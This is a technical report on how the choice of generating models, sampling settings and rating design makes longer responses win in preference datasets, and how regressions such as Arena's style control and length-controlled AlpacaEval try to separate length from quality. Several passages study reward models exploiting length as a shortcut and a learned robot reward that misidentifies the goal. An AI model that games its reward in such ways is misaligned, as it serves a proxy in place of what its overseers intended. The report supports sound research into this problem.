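# Confounding Between Length and Quality in Sampled Response Pairs

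## Preference pairs, reward models and the sources of length bias

Developers often tune large language models on comparisons, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Many thousands of these comparisons are used to train a second model, the reward model, to give any response a numerical score. The developer uses the scores to train the language model further or to pick the best of several drafts. Reward models often score longer responses higher, and language models trained with them tend to grow wordier. One possible reason is that people like long answers. Another is that the models that write better responses also write longer ones, which would confound length with quality in the comparison data. Length would then predict which response wins even if every rater judged quality correctly and ignored length.

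### Making a preference dataset

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt and a response pair, which consists of two responses and a label marking one as chosen and the other as rejected. A response's generator is the model that produced it, together with the model's prompt and sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference pairs for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare responses. The reward model's data covered some 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses, most of them from versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned on human-written examples. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each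 prompt gave between 6 and 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so their labels contain a good deal of noise or personal taste.

Developers also label pairs in other ways. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes graded scales on which raters mark how much better one response is, though developers usually reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training. Some datasets are built by scoring each response separately and pairing the top scorer with a lower-scoring response chosen at random. In mathematics, a program can label responses by checking the final answer. "Chosen" means only better than the other response in the pair, and both may be wrong.

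The rejected response in a preference pair may come from the same model as the chosen one, an earlier version of that model, a generator set up to write badly, or a stock of human-written text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this choice determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. If a dataset pairs a strong model's responses with a weak model's, the reward model learns whatever separates the two, which may well include length.

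### Fitting the reward model

The standard reward model rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives every response a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. For a prompt x and responses A and B,

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance with a lead of 1, 88% with a lead of 2, and 95% with a lead of 3.

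Lambert sets out the usual recipe for fitting the scores. The developer takes a language model and adds a small layer that outputs one number in place of a next word. The model scores both responses in a pair, and the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

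The label records which response won but not which of its features led to the choice, so the loss contains no information about why it won. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls this gap causal ambiguity. The reward model instead learns patterns that hold across many pairs, including a preference for length if longer responses win more often than they lose.

Doing without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the language model on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, keeps the loss above but replaces the score of a response y with

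β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

where π is the model under training, π_ref is the reference copy it started from, and β is a constant. The score is high when the model has become more likely to write y than the reference copy was. Whatever the pairs teach about length goes straight into the language model.

### What pairing within a prompt removes

Only differences in score enter the formula. Add to every score a term f(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and it drops out:

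[r(x, A) + f(x)] − [r(x, B) + f(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, since they then imply the same preferences. DPO relies on this equivalence. Its derivation produces a sum over all possible responses that would take far too much computation, but the sum depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The drawback is that scores have no absolute level. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) explain in causal terms that, under suitable assumptions, preference data can identify the difference between two responses' rewards, but never the rewards themselves.

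Pairing removes one kind of confounding between length and quality, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. If raters instead graded single responses to different prompts, a request to explain a tax rule would draw a long answer and perhaps a generous grade, while a greeting would draw a short answer and a middling grade. Length would then predict the grade because the prompt influenced both.

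The quality of a response can be modeled as the sum of three parts, one from the prompt, one from the generator and one from chance, and its length can be modeled the same way. Subtracting response B's values from response A's cancels the prompt parts, but the generator parts remain if different generators wrote the two responses. If the better generator is also wordier, the differences in quality and length tend to have the same sign across pairs.

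Subtracting one score from the other cancels the prompt's effect only if the prompt adds the same amount to both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a counterexample in which the reward is β(z − γ)², where z is how concise a response is and γ is how concise it ought to be. The coefficient β must be negative for the reward to peak at γ, and γ is higher for summaries than for creative writing. The difference in reward between responses with conciseness z and z′ is β(z − z′)(z + z′ − 2γ), which still depends on γ. The shorter of two responses can therefore be better if the prompt asks for a summary but worse if it asks for a story.

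### The generator as a confounder

A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them correlate. In sampled pairs the generator can be one:

length ← generator → quality → label

Each arrow means "affects". The generator affects a response's length and quality, and only quality directly affects the label. Length affects neither quality nor the label, so padding a response with empty sentences would not make the rater more likely to prefer it. Longer responses still win more often in the dataset because the generator affects both their length and, through quality, their label.

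There is good evidence that a response's quality depends on which model generated it. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset of responses from many models with AI-assigned scores, the scores broadly follow the models' capabilities, and larger models generally do better than smaller ones. For AI-generated video, *IsoVRBench* (2026) tried to predict human preferences in several benchmarks from only the names of the two generators. The predictions matched between 74% and 78% of the labels, more than those of a leading video reward model on the same benchmarks. On one benchmark, the weakest generator won 17% of its comparisons and the strongest won 81%. These figures don't involve length, but they show how well the generator's identity can predict preference labels. Any habit more common in strong generators, such as wordiness, will therefore also predict the labels to some extent.

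Published causal diagrams of length bias differ in the arrows they include. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) draws length as a nuisance feature that correlates with the features that matter, and suggests that the correlation could come from a shared causal parent or from annotators who lean towards longer text. The paper calls length the confounding factor, though strictly the confounder is the shared parent. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) draws an arrow straight from length to the label to represent biased raters. The diagram above omits that arrow.

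### Three origins of a length heuristic

A length heuristic is a learned tendency to score a response higher because it is longer. A reward model without this heuristic may still give longer responses higher scores on average because they are better. A model shows the heuristic when it scores the longer of two equally good responses higher.

Length bias can come from raters who pick the longer response even when it is no better. A reward model that fits their labels well will reproduce this preference.

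Length bias can come from sampling, when the generators that write good responses also write long ones. A reward model that uses length is then fitting its data correctly. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes reward models as exploiting surface cues that do predict the chosen response in the training set.

Length bias can also come from learning, when a network relies on length because it is easier to extract from a text than correctness is. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) isolated this effect using artificial datasets with two features. One feature predicted the right class 90% of the time, and the other, which was usually less reliable, was scaled up to make it easier to extract. Even networks with one layer of nonlinear units relied on the easy feature more than a statistically optimal classifier would, sometimes more than on the better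 feature, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models stayed close to the optimum. Because the easy feature always predicted the class better than chance, the experiments show networks exaggerating a correlation already present in the data. In preference pairs, raters or sampling must first introduce that correlation.

Length-heuristic agreement, the share of pairs in which the longer response is chosen, does not reveal where length bias comes from. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines it equivalently as the accuracy of always guessing the longer response. At 50%, length alone does not predict which response was chosen. *RRM* (2024) found agreement of around 60% in one training set. Raters with a mild preference for length could produce that number, and so could flawless raters judging pairs that include responses from a strong, wordy generator.

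In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time. Averaged over five features, including length, the exaggeration had a slight negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) and a clear positive one with a reward model's choices (+0.36). Human taste is therefore unlikely to fully explain the reward model's preference for these features. The people who labelled the original training data may still have contributed to it, since the comparison used new raters and only 100 pairs per feature.

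From here on, this report assumes that every rater is accurate, in order to isolate the effect of sampling. An accurate rater is a person, program or model whose labels always follow true quality and never length itself. Few human raters meet this standard, though a program that checks sums comes close. The assumption removes the causal arrow from length to label, so any remaining length heuristic must originate in sampling, even if learning then amplifies it.

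A reward model can learn the wrong objective from correct labels if the sampled behaviour doesn't clearly separate that objective from the right one. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for simulated robots on preferences that came from a known true reward, so the labels contained no errors. In one task, a robot arm brings a spoon to a patient's mouth. Most of the sampled movements approached from the front, so "close to the mouth" and "as far back as possible" were hard to tell apart in the data. The learned reward agreed with 97.6% of unseen labels, but the robot trained on it pushed the spoon towards the back of the head and even behind it. It succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward.

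Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran a similar test on text. They took responses with known ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following, and set the labels by a fixed formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. Then they varied how strongly the two ratings correlated in the training data and tested on pairs with the correlation reversed. With no correlation in training, accuracy fell from 69.3% on familiar data to 64.5% on the reversed data. With a correlation of 0.9, it fell from 67.6% to 57.8%. The reward model failed to separate the two features' contributions, even though both counted towards the true reward, which made this a milder problem than having a feature that is irrelevant to the reward.

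### When the longer answer is the better one

Length can also be a real part of quality, since complete answers are seldom short. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that open-ended questions often call for explanation and evidence, and that some users explicitly ask for detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work on training with rubrics in which criteria for what a response should contain carried 90% of the weight. Longer responses to a given prompt met more of those criteria, while criteria for what a response should avoid showed no such link with length. A program that applied this rubric perfectly could therefore favour long responses without measuring length.

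On such prompts an accurate rater will often choose the longer response, and should. The error is rewarding length that adds nothing. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore requires only that length not affect the reward when correctness is held fixed. It tests this on grade-school mathematics, where brief and long-winded solutions can be equally correct. A reward model built on DeBERTa, an older language model, scored the long-winded solutions higher. Some state-of-the-art reward models scored them lower, which is also an error by this standard.

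## How the choice of models and sampling settings makes the better response the longer one

If every rater is accurate, length can predict the label only when the better response also tends to be longer. This depends largely on which models wrote the responses, and developers choose the models before any rater sees a pair.

### Four ways to sample a pair

The simplest design samples one model twice on the same prompt. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of training data for safety, gives two examples. The responses in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, come mainly from one model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, a rough measure of a model's size). Those in BeaverTails, a safety dataset, come from a model with 7 billion. When both responses come from the same model, differences between models can't make the better one longer,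 though length may still correlate with quality among that model's responses.

Other datasets draw on a pool of models. UltraFeedback sends each prompt to four of 17 models, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, drew on 20. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar recipe for Tülu 3, an open language model, in which GPT-4o scores answers from several strong models. The two responses in a pair usually come from different models, but a model that writes the chosen response in one pair may write the rejected response in another.

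Some developers pair the same strong model with the same weak model throughout a dataset. Wang and colleagues cite a dataset from Intel in which GPT-4 wrote every chosen response and the much weaker LLaMA-13B wrote every rejected one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes the same design for 200,000 prompts, with chosen responses from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size.

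A pair can also come from giving the same model two contrasting prompts. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) used a positive prompt, which encourages the model to follow a principle such as harmlessness, and a negative prompt, which encourages it to break that principle. They labeled the response to the positive prompt as chosen, with no human rater, and argued that the contrast makes the labels cleaner. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) objects that the positive prompt does not always produce the better response, because models misunderstand instructions and sampling is random.

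Because a generator includes its prompt, RLCD's pairs come from two generators even though it uses only one model. Any difference in length that the two prompts cause will affect the whole dataset. The slides by Yang and colleagues illustrate alignment with two replies to a user who finds someone called Joe annoying. The bad reply joins in with hating Joe and is seven words long. The good one offers sympathy, asks what Joe did and suggests that he may be having a bad day, which takes 24 words. One example is weak evidence about the average, but considerate replies could easily be longer than rude ones.

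### Labelling pairs by model size

Geng and colleagues also dropped the rater from ordinary strong-against-weak pairs. Their delta-learning hypothesis holds that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if both are worse than what it already writes.

The researchers first tested this by counting the bold section headings in a response. A small Llama model averaged 5.9 headings. They gave it pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected response had two. Training the model only to imitate the chosen responses cut the average to 4.4, as expected. Training it on the pairs with DPO raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The result supports the hypothesis and shows that a small surface difference can have a large effect when it is in the same direction in every pair.

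Geng and colleagues create a difference in quality cheaply by pairing models of different sizes. Under their delta-learning heuristic, a small model writes the chosen response and the next-smallest model in the same family writes the rejected one. Their best dataset used Qwen 2.5 3B for the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B for the rejected ones. Training on it raised the average score of an early version of Tülu 3 across 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which cost about $10,000 to score with GPT-4o, raised the same model's average to 63.0.

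When the researchers had GPT-4o judge their best dataset, it agreed with the size-based labels 80.5% of the time. By its judgement, then, about one label in five is wrong, and the heuristic is no accurate rater. It matters here because it takes the generator's influence to the limit. The label is simply a record of which model wrote the response:

length ← generator → label

The quality of a response no longer affects its label. The labels still agree with quality most of the time, but only because the larger model usually writes the better response.

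According to *Olmo 3*, the developers adopted the heuristic for their reasoning model because training the model to imitate Qwen3 32B had started to make it worse. They also found too few open reasoning models to form a varied pool.

### How well a surface feature predicts the label

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well a single feature of the responses predicts such labels. The feature can be anything a response either has or lacks, such as a length over 300 words. One model writes the chosen responses, which have the feature at a rate p_c, and another writes the rejected responses, which have it at a rate p_r. A guesser who sees only this feature bets that the response with it is the chosen one, and tosses a coin if both responses have it or neither does.

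Let a be the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, and b the share in which only the rejected response has it. The guesser is right in all of the first group, in none of the second and in half of the remaining pairs:

accuracy = a + ½(1 − a − b) = ½ + ½(a − b).

Pairs in which both responses have the feature add equally to p_c and p_r, so a − b equals p_c − p_r. If the rejected responses show the feature more often, the guesser can bet the other way, so only the size of the gap matters:

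accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

This is Proposition 1 of the paper. If 80% of one model's responses are longer than 300 words and 30% of the other's are, the guesser is right 75% of the time. Curci and colleagues derive the formula by multiplying probabilities, which requires the two responses to be independent. The subtraction above doesn't require independence, which is useful because a prompt that calls for an essay lengthens both responses.

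The formula doesn't include the number of pairs, so adding more pairs from the same two models leaves the shortcut exactly as strong, but it makes the shortcut easier to learn. Suppose the two rates differ by ten percentage points, so that the feature is right 55% of the time. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about five points, and the pattern could be mistaken for chance. With 200,000 pairs, the standard error is about a tenth of a point, which is too small for chance to explain the pattern.

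An average over the whole dataset can also hide the shortcut, according to a corollary in the paper. For example, a dataset might be half mathematics and half programming. The model behind the chosen responses exceeds 300 words in 70% of its mathematics responses and 30% of its programming responses, while the other model does the reverse. Each model exceeds 300 words half the time overall, so whether a response is that long appears not to predict the label. Within either subject, however, it predicts the label 70% of the time. A reward model reads the prompt as well as the response, so it can learn to favour long answers in mathematics and short ones in programming. Length-heuristic agreement of 50% across a mixed dataset is therefore weak evidence that length and quality are unconfounded.

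A fixed cutoff can also miss a length difference. If every chosen response were ten words longer than its partner, a 300-word cutoff would seldom fall between their lengths, but comparing the lengths would always identify the chosen response.

The proposition also applies to features other than length. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on responses to grade-school mathematics problems, using formatting features such as bold text and answer markers but not length. Given a random chosen response and a random rejected one, the classifier scored the chosen one higher 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another. One of these pairs had almost no difference in response length.

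### Which models write the longer response

To measure length, Curci and colleagues had five pairs of models answer the prompts from an existing preference dataset. They labelled the larger model's response as chosen in every pair, so "chosen longer" in the table means the larger model wrote more. The row for many models describes the original dataset, in which an AI judge ranked the responses.

| Chosen response from | Rejected response from | Chosen longer | Median difference (characters) |
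|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 27B | Gemma2 9B | 87.0% | +723 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 0.6B | 81.7% | +510 |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 81.5% | +524 |
| Many models | Many models | 55.3% | +64 |
| OLMo2 7B | OLMo2 1B | 47.7% | 0 |
| OLMo2 32B | OLMo2 1B | 43.8% | −8 |

The five pairings shared the same prompts and sampling settings, so the differences among them come from the models. The way developers trained each model family to write is a likelier explanation than the size gap within each pair, which does not account for the differences. The Gemma pair shows the strongest length difference, although its larger model has only three times as many parameters as the smaller one. The largest OLMo2 model writes slightly less than its partner, despite having 32 times as many parameters. Replacing Qwen3 4B with a model eight times its size changed almost nothing.

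In the OLMo2 7B row, the median difference is zero, so the chosen response is shorter in at most half of the pairs, and some pairs must have responses of equal length. Length is almost no help in predicting which response was chosen. In the OLMo2 32B row, the chosen response is shorter in at least half of the pairs, but the median difference is only eight characters, less than two words.

When larger models do write more, the extra text may be useful. Geng and colleagues read pairs of responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B and found that the 3B model gave more detail on some factual questions, and on others wrote out its reasoning where the 1.5B model gave only an answer. Curci and colleagues' table does not separate such content from padding in Gemma's extra 723 characters.

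### A thousand pairs with an accurate rater

An accurate rater sometimes prefers the weaker model's response, which weakens the link between length and label but does not eliminate it. Suppose that a strong and a weak model each answer 1,000 prompts, and the strong model's response is longer in 800 pairs. The strong model's response is better in 70% of those pairs and in 70% of the other 200, and the rater always picks the better response.

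| | Strong model wins | Weak model wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model's response is longer | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Weak model's response is longer | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The longer response wins 560 + 60 = 620 times, so length-heuristic agreement is 62%, close to the roughly 60% that *RRM* found in a real training set. Yet length has no effect on which response wins in this example, since the strong model wins 70% of the pairs in both rows. If we know which model wrote each response, length doesn't help us predict the winner. But a reward model is given only the text, and length helps it predict which model wrote each response.

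The example follows a general rule. Let w be the share of pairs that the strong model wins and q the share in which its response is longer. If winning does not depend on length once the writers are known, then

agreement = wq + (1 − w)(1 − q) = ½ + ½(2w − 1)(2q − 1).

With w = 0.7 and q = 0.8, agreement is 62%. It falls to 50% if the two models are equally good or if each writes the longer response half the time. The delta-learning heuristic sets w to 1, so the labels reflect the full difference in length between the models and agreement equals q. If a rater picked Qwen3 4B's response 80% of the time, regardless of length, the 81.7% in Curci and colleagues' table would fall to 69%.

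The rule also means that a wider gap in ability makes the confounding worse if the gap in wordiness stays the same. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how the gap in reasoning quality within pairs changes as the stronger model improves. They used a 3-billion-parameter model to write every rejected response and had an AI judge score both responses from 1 to 5. On how well each step follows from the last, the chosen responses led by 0.96 points when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote them and by 2.08 when a 49-billion-parameter model did. With a lead that large, the weaker model should rarely write the better response.

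Lee and colleagues recommend making the capability gap between the two models as large as possible, because their trained model then did better at science and programming. Following this advice will also strengthen the correlation between the labels and any difference in length between the two models' responses.

### Temperature, selection and token limits

Temperature can also confound length with quality, but there is little direct evidence on how much it matters. Curci and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.2, so temperature doesn't confound their comparison, but they didn't measure its effect. Confounding can arise when a developer samples the two responses at different temperatures. If the higher temperature produces rambling mistakes, for example, the longer responses would tend to be the worse ones.

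Selection among several drafts has a more predictable effect. In one design that Wang and colleagues tested, a model writes several responses to each prompt, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. If the reward model uses length as a heuristic, the labels will reflect it. But even a perfectly accurate reward model strengthens any existing link between length and quality among the drafts.

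Suppose that the length and quality of one model's responses to a prompt follow bell curves, with a weak correlation of 0.2 between them. If the developer draws two responses at random, the longer one is better 56% of the time. If the developer draws eight and keeps only the best and the worst, the longer of the two is better about 66% of the time. This is because the best and worst of eight differ in quality by 2.8 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.1 for a random pair, and the larger quality gap comes with a larger difference in length.

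Wang and colleagues also picked the best and worst responses from pools of six and eleven models. The best response tends to come from a strong model and the worst from a weak one, so this selection brings the data closer to a design that deliberately pairs strong models with weak ones.

Token limits can instead make the longer response the worse one. Developers usually cap the number of tokens, or word fragments, that a model may write. A response that reaches the cap is among the longest in the dataset but is unfinished, so an accurate rater will often reject it. Curci and colleagues set a cap of 2,048 tokens and discarded every response that reached it to keep truncation from biasing their results.

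Geng and colleagues found longer rejected responses in all three of the datasets they built with their heuristic:

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen, average tokens | Rejected, average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 779 | 1,041 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 777 | 1,318 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 709 | 777 |

They suspect that the smallest models are the cause, since these sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. In the original Tülu 3 data, where GPT-4o chose among responses from strong models, the two averages were almost the same, at 444 and 441 tokens.

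These averages may be compatible with Curci and colleagues' finding that the larger Qwen3 models usually wrote the longer response, though they seem to contradict it, because a few runaway responses can change an average a lot. For example, if the chosen response is 50 tokens longer in 90 of 100 pairs, but in the other ten the rejected response repeats itself and ends up 1,500 tokens longer, the rejected responses are 105 tokens longer on average. The difference could also arise because the two teams used different generations of Qwen.

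Throwing away truncated responses removes examples of long, bad responses, which a reward model must be trained on to learn that length and quality are separate. Endlessly repetitive responses are poor examples of this kind, since a reward model can learn to penalise repetition and still favour ordinary padding. But if a developer removes them, nearly every long response left in the data may be a good one.

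### When the better response is the shorter one

Changing the prompts can be enough to reverse the confound. Wang and colleagues built pairs from two datasets in the same way. They kept each dataset's chosen response and used a new response from the model they were about to train as the rejected one. The rejected responses were longer on average than the chosen ones for prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, but shorter for general prompts from UltraFeedback. This may be because the best answer to a dangerous request can be a brief refusal, while a harmful answer goes into detail. A reward model trained on the safety pairs could learn to favour short responses, and one trained on the general pairs could learn to favour long ones.

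On reasoning tasks, too, the better response may be the shorter one. Lee and colleagues' judge scored responses on their ratio of signal to noise, among other qualities, and took off points for redundant calculations, digressions and wordy commentary. The stronger model's lead on this score grew from 0.53 points with the 7-billion-parameter model to 1.34 with the 49-billion-parameter one. The score measures how much of a response is useful rather than how long it is, so the stronger models could still have written more. But if weak models go wrong by taking needless steps, their wrong answers will be long, and the shorter response will be the one accurately labelled as better.

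If the strong model writes the shorter response in 800 of the thousand pairs and its win rate stays at 70%, the longer response wins only 380 times. The rater still judges every pair as accurately as before.

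## Separating the effect of sampling from the taste of raters

Biased raters and confounded sampling can produce the same rate of agreement between preference labels and a rule that picks the longer response. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the chosen responses were generally longer. They attributed this to labellers who prefer detail, but it could also happen because stronger models write longer responses. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a record of which model generated each response.

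### Adding the generators to the regression

Give each generator a number θ for its strength, and let d be the length of response A minus the length of response B. Then fit

logit P(A wins) = θ_A − θ_B + γ·d,

where the logit of a probability p is its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with the generator's average strength, plus a bonus for length, in place of a separate score for each response. Sports statisticians use the same form. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) describes a version in which γ is the advantage of playing at home.

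Fitting the regression twice, first without the generator-strength terms θ and then with them, separates the two effects. The length coefficient γ falls to zero in the second fit if length predicts the winner only because stronger generators write more, but remains nonzero if raters like longer text.

The table applies this to two sets of 1,000 pairs. The first is the earlier example of an accurate rater judging a strong model, A, against a weak one, B. In the second, the models are equally good and the raters pick the longer response 62% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, d is 1 if A's response is longer and −1 if it is shorter.

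| | Accurate rater, unequal models | Raters who like length, equal models |
|---|---|---|
| A wins when its response is longer (800 pairs) | 560 (70%) | 496 (62%) |
| A wins when its response is shorter (200 pairs) | 140 (70%) | 76 (38%) |
| Longer response wins | 620 | 620 |
| γ without the θ terms | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| γ with the θ terms | 0 | 0.49 |

Without the θ terms, the regression fits only the 62%, so γ = log(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49 in both columns. With the θ terms, the accurate rater's votes give two equations. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85, so θ_A − θ_B + γ = 0.85 when A's response is longer and θ_A − θ_B − γ = 0.85 when it is shorter. Both equations hold only if γ = 0.

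This works only because the weak model sometimes writes the longer response. If the strong model had written the longer response in all 1,000 pairs, we would have only the first equation, and any split of the 0.85 between strength and length would fit the votes equally well. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) states that every model must have some long and some short responses. This is a form of overlap, which means that the data contain every combination needed to tell two causes apart.

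### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The best-known regression of this kind ranks the models in Chatbot Arena by their estimated strength. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the research group then running the site, added four style differences between the two responses: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The regression divides the difference in length by the two responses' combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between responses of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between responses of 500 and 520 (0.02).

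After normalisation, the length coefficient was 0.267 when length was the only style term and 0.249 with all four style terms, where none of the other three coefficients exceeded 0.031. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, then a response one standard deviation longer than its rival has a 56% chance of winning when the models are equally strong and the formatting is the same. With all four controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

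The regression controls for each model's average strength and the amount of formatting, but not for the prompt, the voter or the quality of the particular response. The post gives no vote count or margin of error. It also does not report γ without the θ values, which LMSYS wanted for its ranking. Its figures therefore show that length still predicts votes after controlling for model strength, but not how much of the original correlation model strength explained.

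Arena, as the site is now called, has kept revising the model. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the ranking for search went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 the developers added terms for two biases in votes that interrupt an ordinary chat. Voters favoured the response on the left and models from the same organisation as the one they had been talking to. A length coefficient estimated on one kind of task may therefore not apply to another.

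A blog post by Liu (2026), which analysed about 98,000 Arena votes, comes closest to comparing γ with and without generator strength. Liu looked separately at votes between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, rather than adding θ terms. In such pairs θ_A − θ_B is close to zero, so omitting it has little effect on the estimate of γ. The coefficient on word count was 0.14 in these close matches, down from 0.58.

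That is a fall of three quarters, which suggests that much of length's apparent effect in Arena comes from which models are paired. The estimate is rough because the regression included ten other style features, and some of them, such as paragraph structure, had larger coefficients in the close matches. These features may have absorbed part of the word-count coefficient.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

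AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model on 805 instructions. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected its scores using results from more than 120 models. In slightly changed notation, their regression is

logit P(model m beats baseline b) = θ_m − θ_b + γ_m · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · h_x,

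where s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The function tanh levels off, so the tenth extra paragraph counts for less than the first. The last term allows for the difficulty h_x of each instruction, since a model may do well on easy requests and badly on hard ones. Each model has its own length coefficient γ_m.

Dubois and colleagues compute the corrected win rate by setting d to zero and averaging the predictions over the instructions. This estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its responses were as long as the baseline's. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to be as detailed as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98. This increase is only modest evidence for the correction,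 because Arena voters may also have favored longer responses.

The correction doesn't remove every effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the length it asked for. Some of that movement may reflect real differences in quality, since telling a model to be brief also changes the content of its responses, and it may leave out things the user needed.

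### What the length coefficient still mixes

Even with the θ terms, γ combines raters' liking for length with real differences in quality between one generator's longer and shorter responses. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. A θ value can't capture these differences because it averages over everything the generator wrote.

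Even a weak correlation between length and quality is enough to matter. In the earlier example of one model sampled twice, the correlation was 0.2 and the longer response was better 56% of the time. If an accurate rater voted on those pairs, γ would be about 0.26, with length again coded as 1 or −1. Arena's coefficient is similar in size, although Arena measures length differently, so voters with no preference for length could have produced one like it.

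The estimate of γ can also be biased when a model's strength varies by subject. Suppose that model A wins 80% of its programming comparisons and 50% of its writing comparisons, regardless of length. It writes the longer response to 80% of the programming prompts and 20% of the writing prompts. If the two subjects have equally many prompts, A wins 74% of the pairs in which its response is longer and 56% of the others. The regression then gives γ = 0.40, even though length makes no difference within either subject. Fitting a separate θ for each subject corrects this, and AlpacaEval's instruction term serves a similar purpose.

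Dubois and colleagues encountered an extreme form of this problem when they cut most of GPT-4's responses down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length correction raised it to 25.9%. Nearly every bad response was short, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted far more wins at equal length. A penalty on large length coefficients lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

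*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that votes alone cannot distinguish a feature that makes responses better from one that every rater happens to favour, so more votes on the same pairs would not help. Adding a constant c to the reward for having the feature and subtracting c from every rater's bias towards it leaves the predicted votes unchanged.

Their experiment used MultiPref, a dataset with 30,847 human judgments of 10,461 response pairs. They counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner, and found that the long response won with log-odds of 0.99, or about 73% of the time. They then trained language models with DPO while also estimating a single length bias for all raters. The estimates were between 0.69 and 0.81, because the language models' own scores accounted for the rest. But they also proved that the votes do not determine this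 split. It depends on where training starts, so it does not measure how much of the 0.99 came from the raters' taste.

### Designs that separate taste from quality

Separating raters' taste from quality requires evidence about quality that doesn't come from the same votes. Mathematics problems can provide it, since a program can check every answer. A researcher could fit the regression to the program's labels and then to human votes on the same pairs. Any nonzero γ in the first fit must come from the responses, because the program checks only whether the answer is correct. A larger γ in the second fit would suggest that the raters' taste for length also contributes. Careless raters pull every coefficient towards zero, however, so it is fairer to compare the ratio of γ to the gap in θ between the two fits than to compare γ alone.

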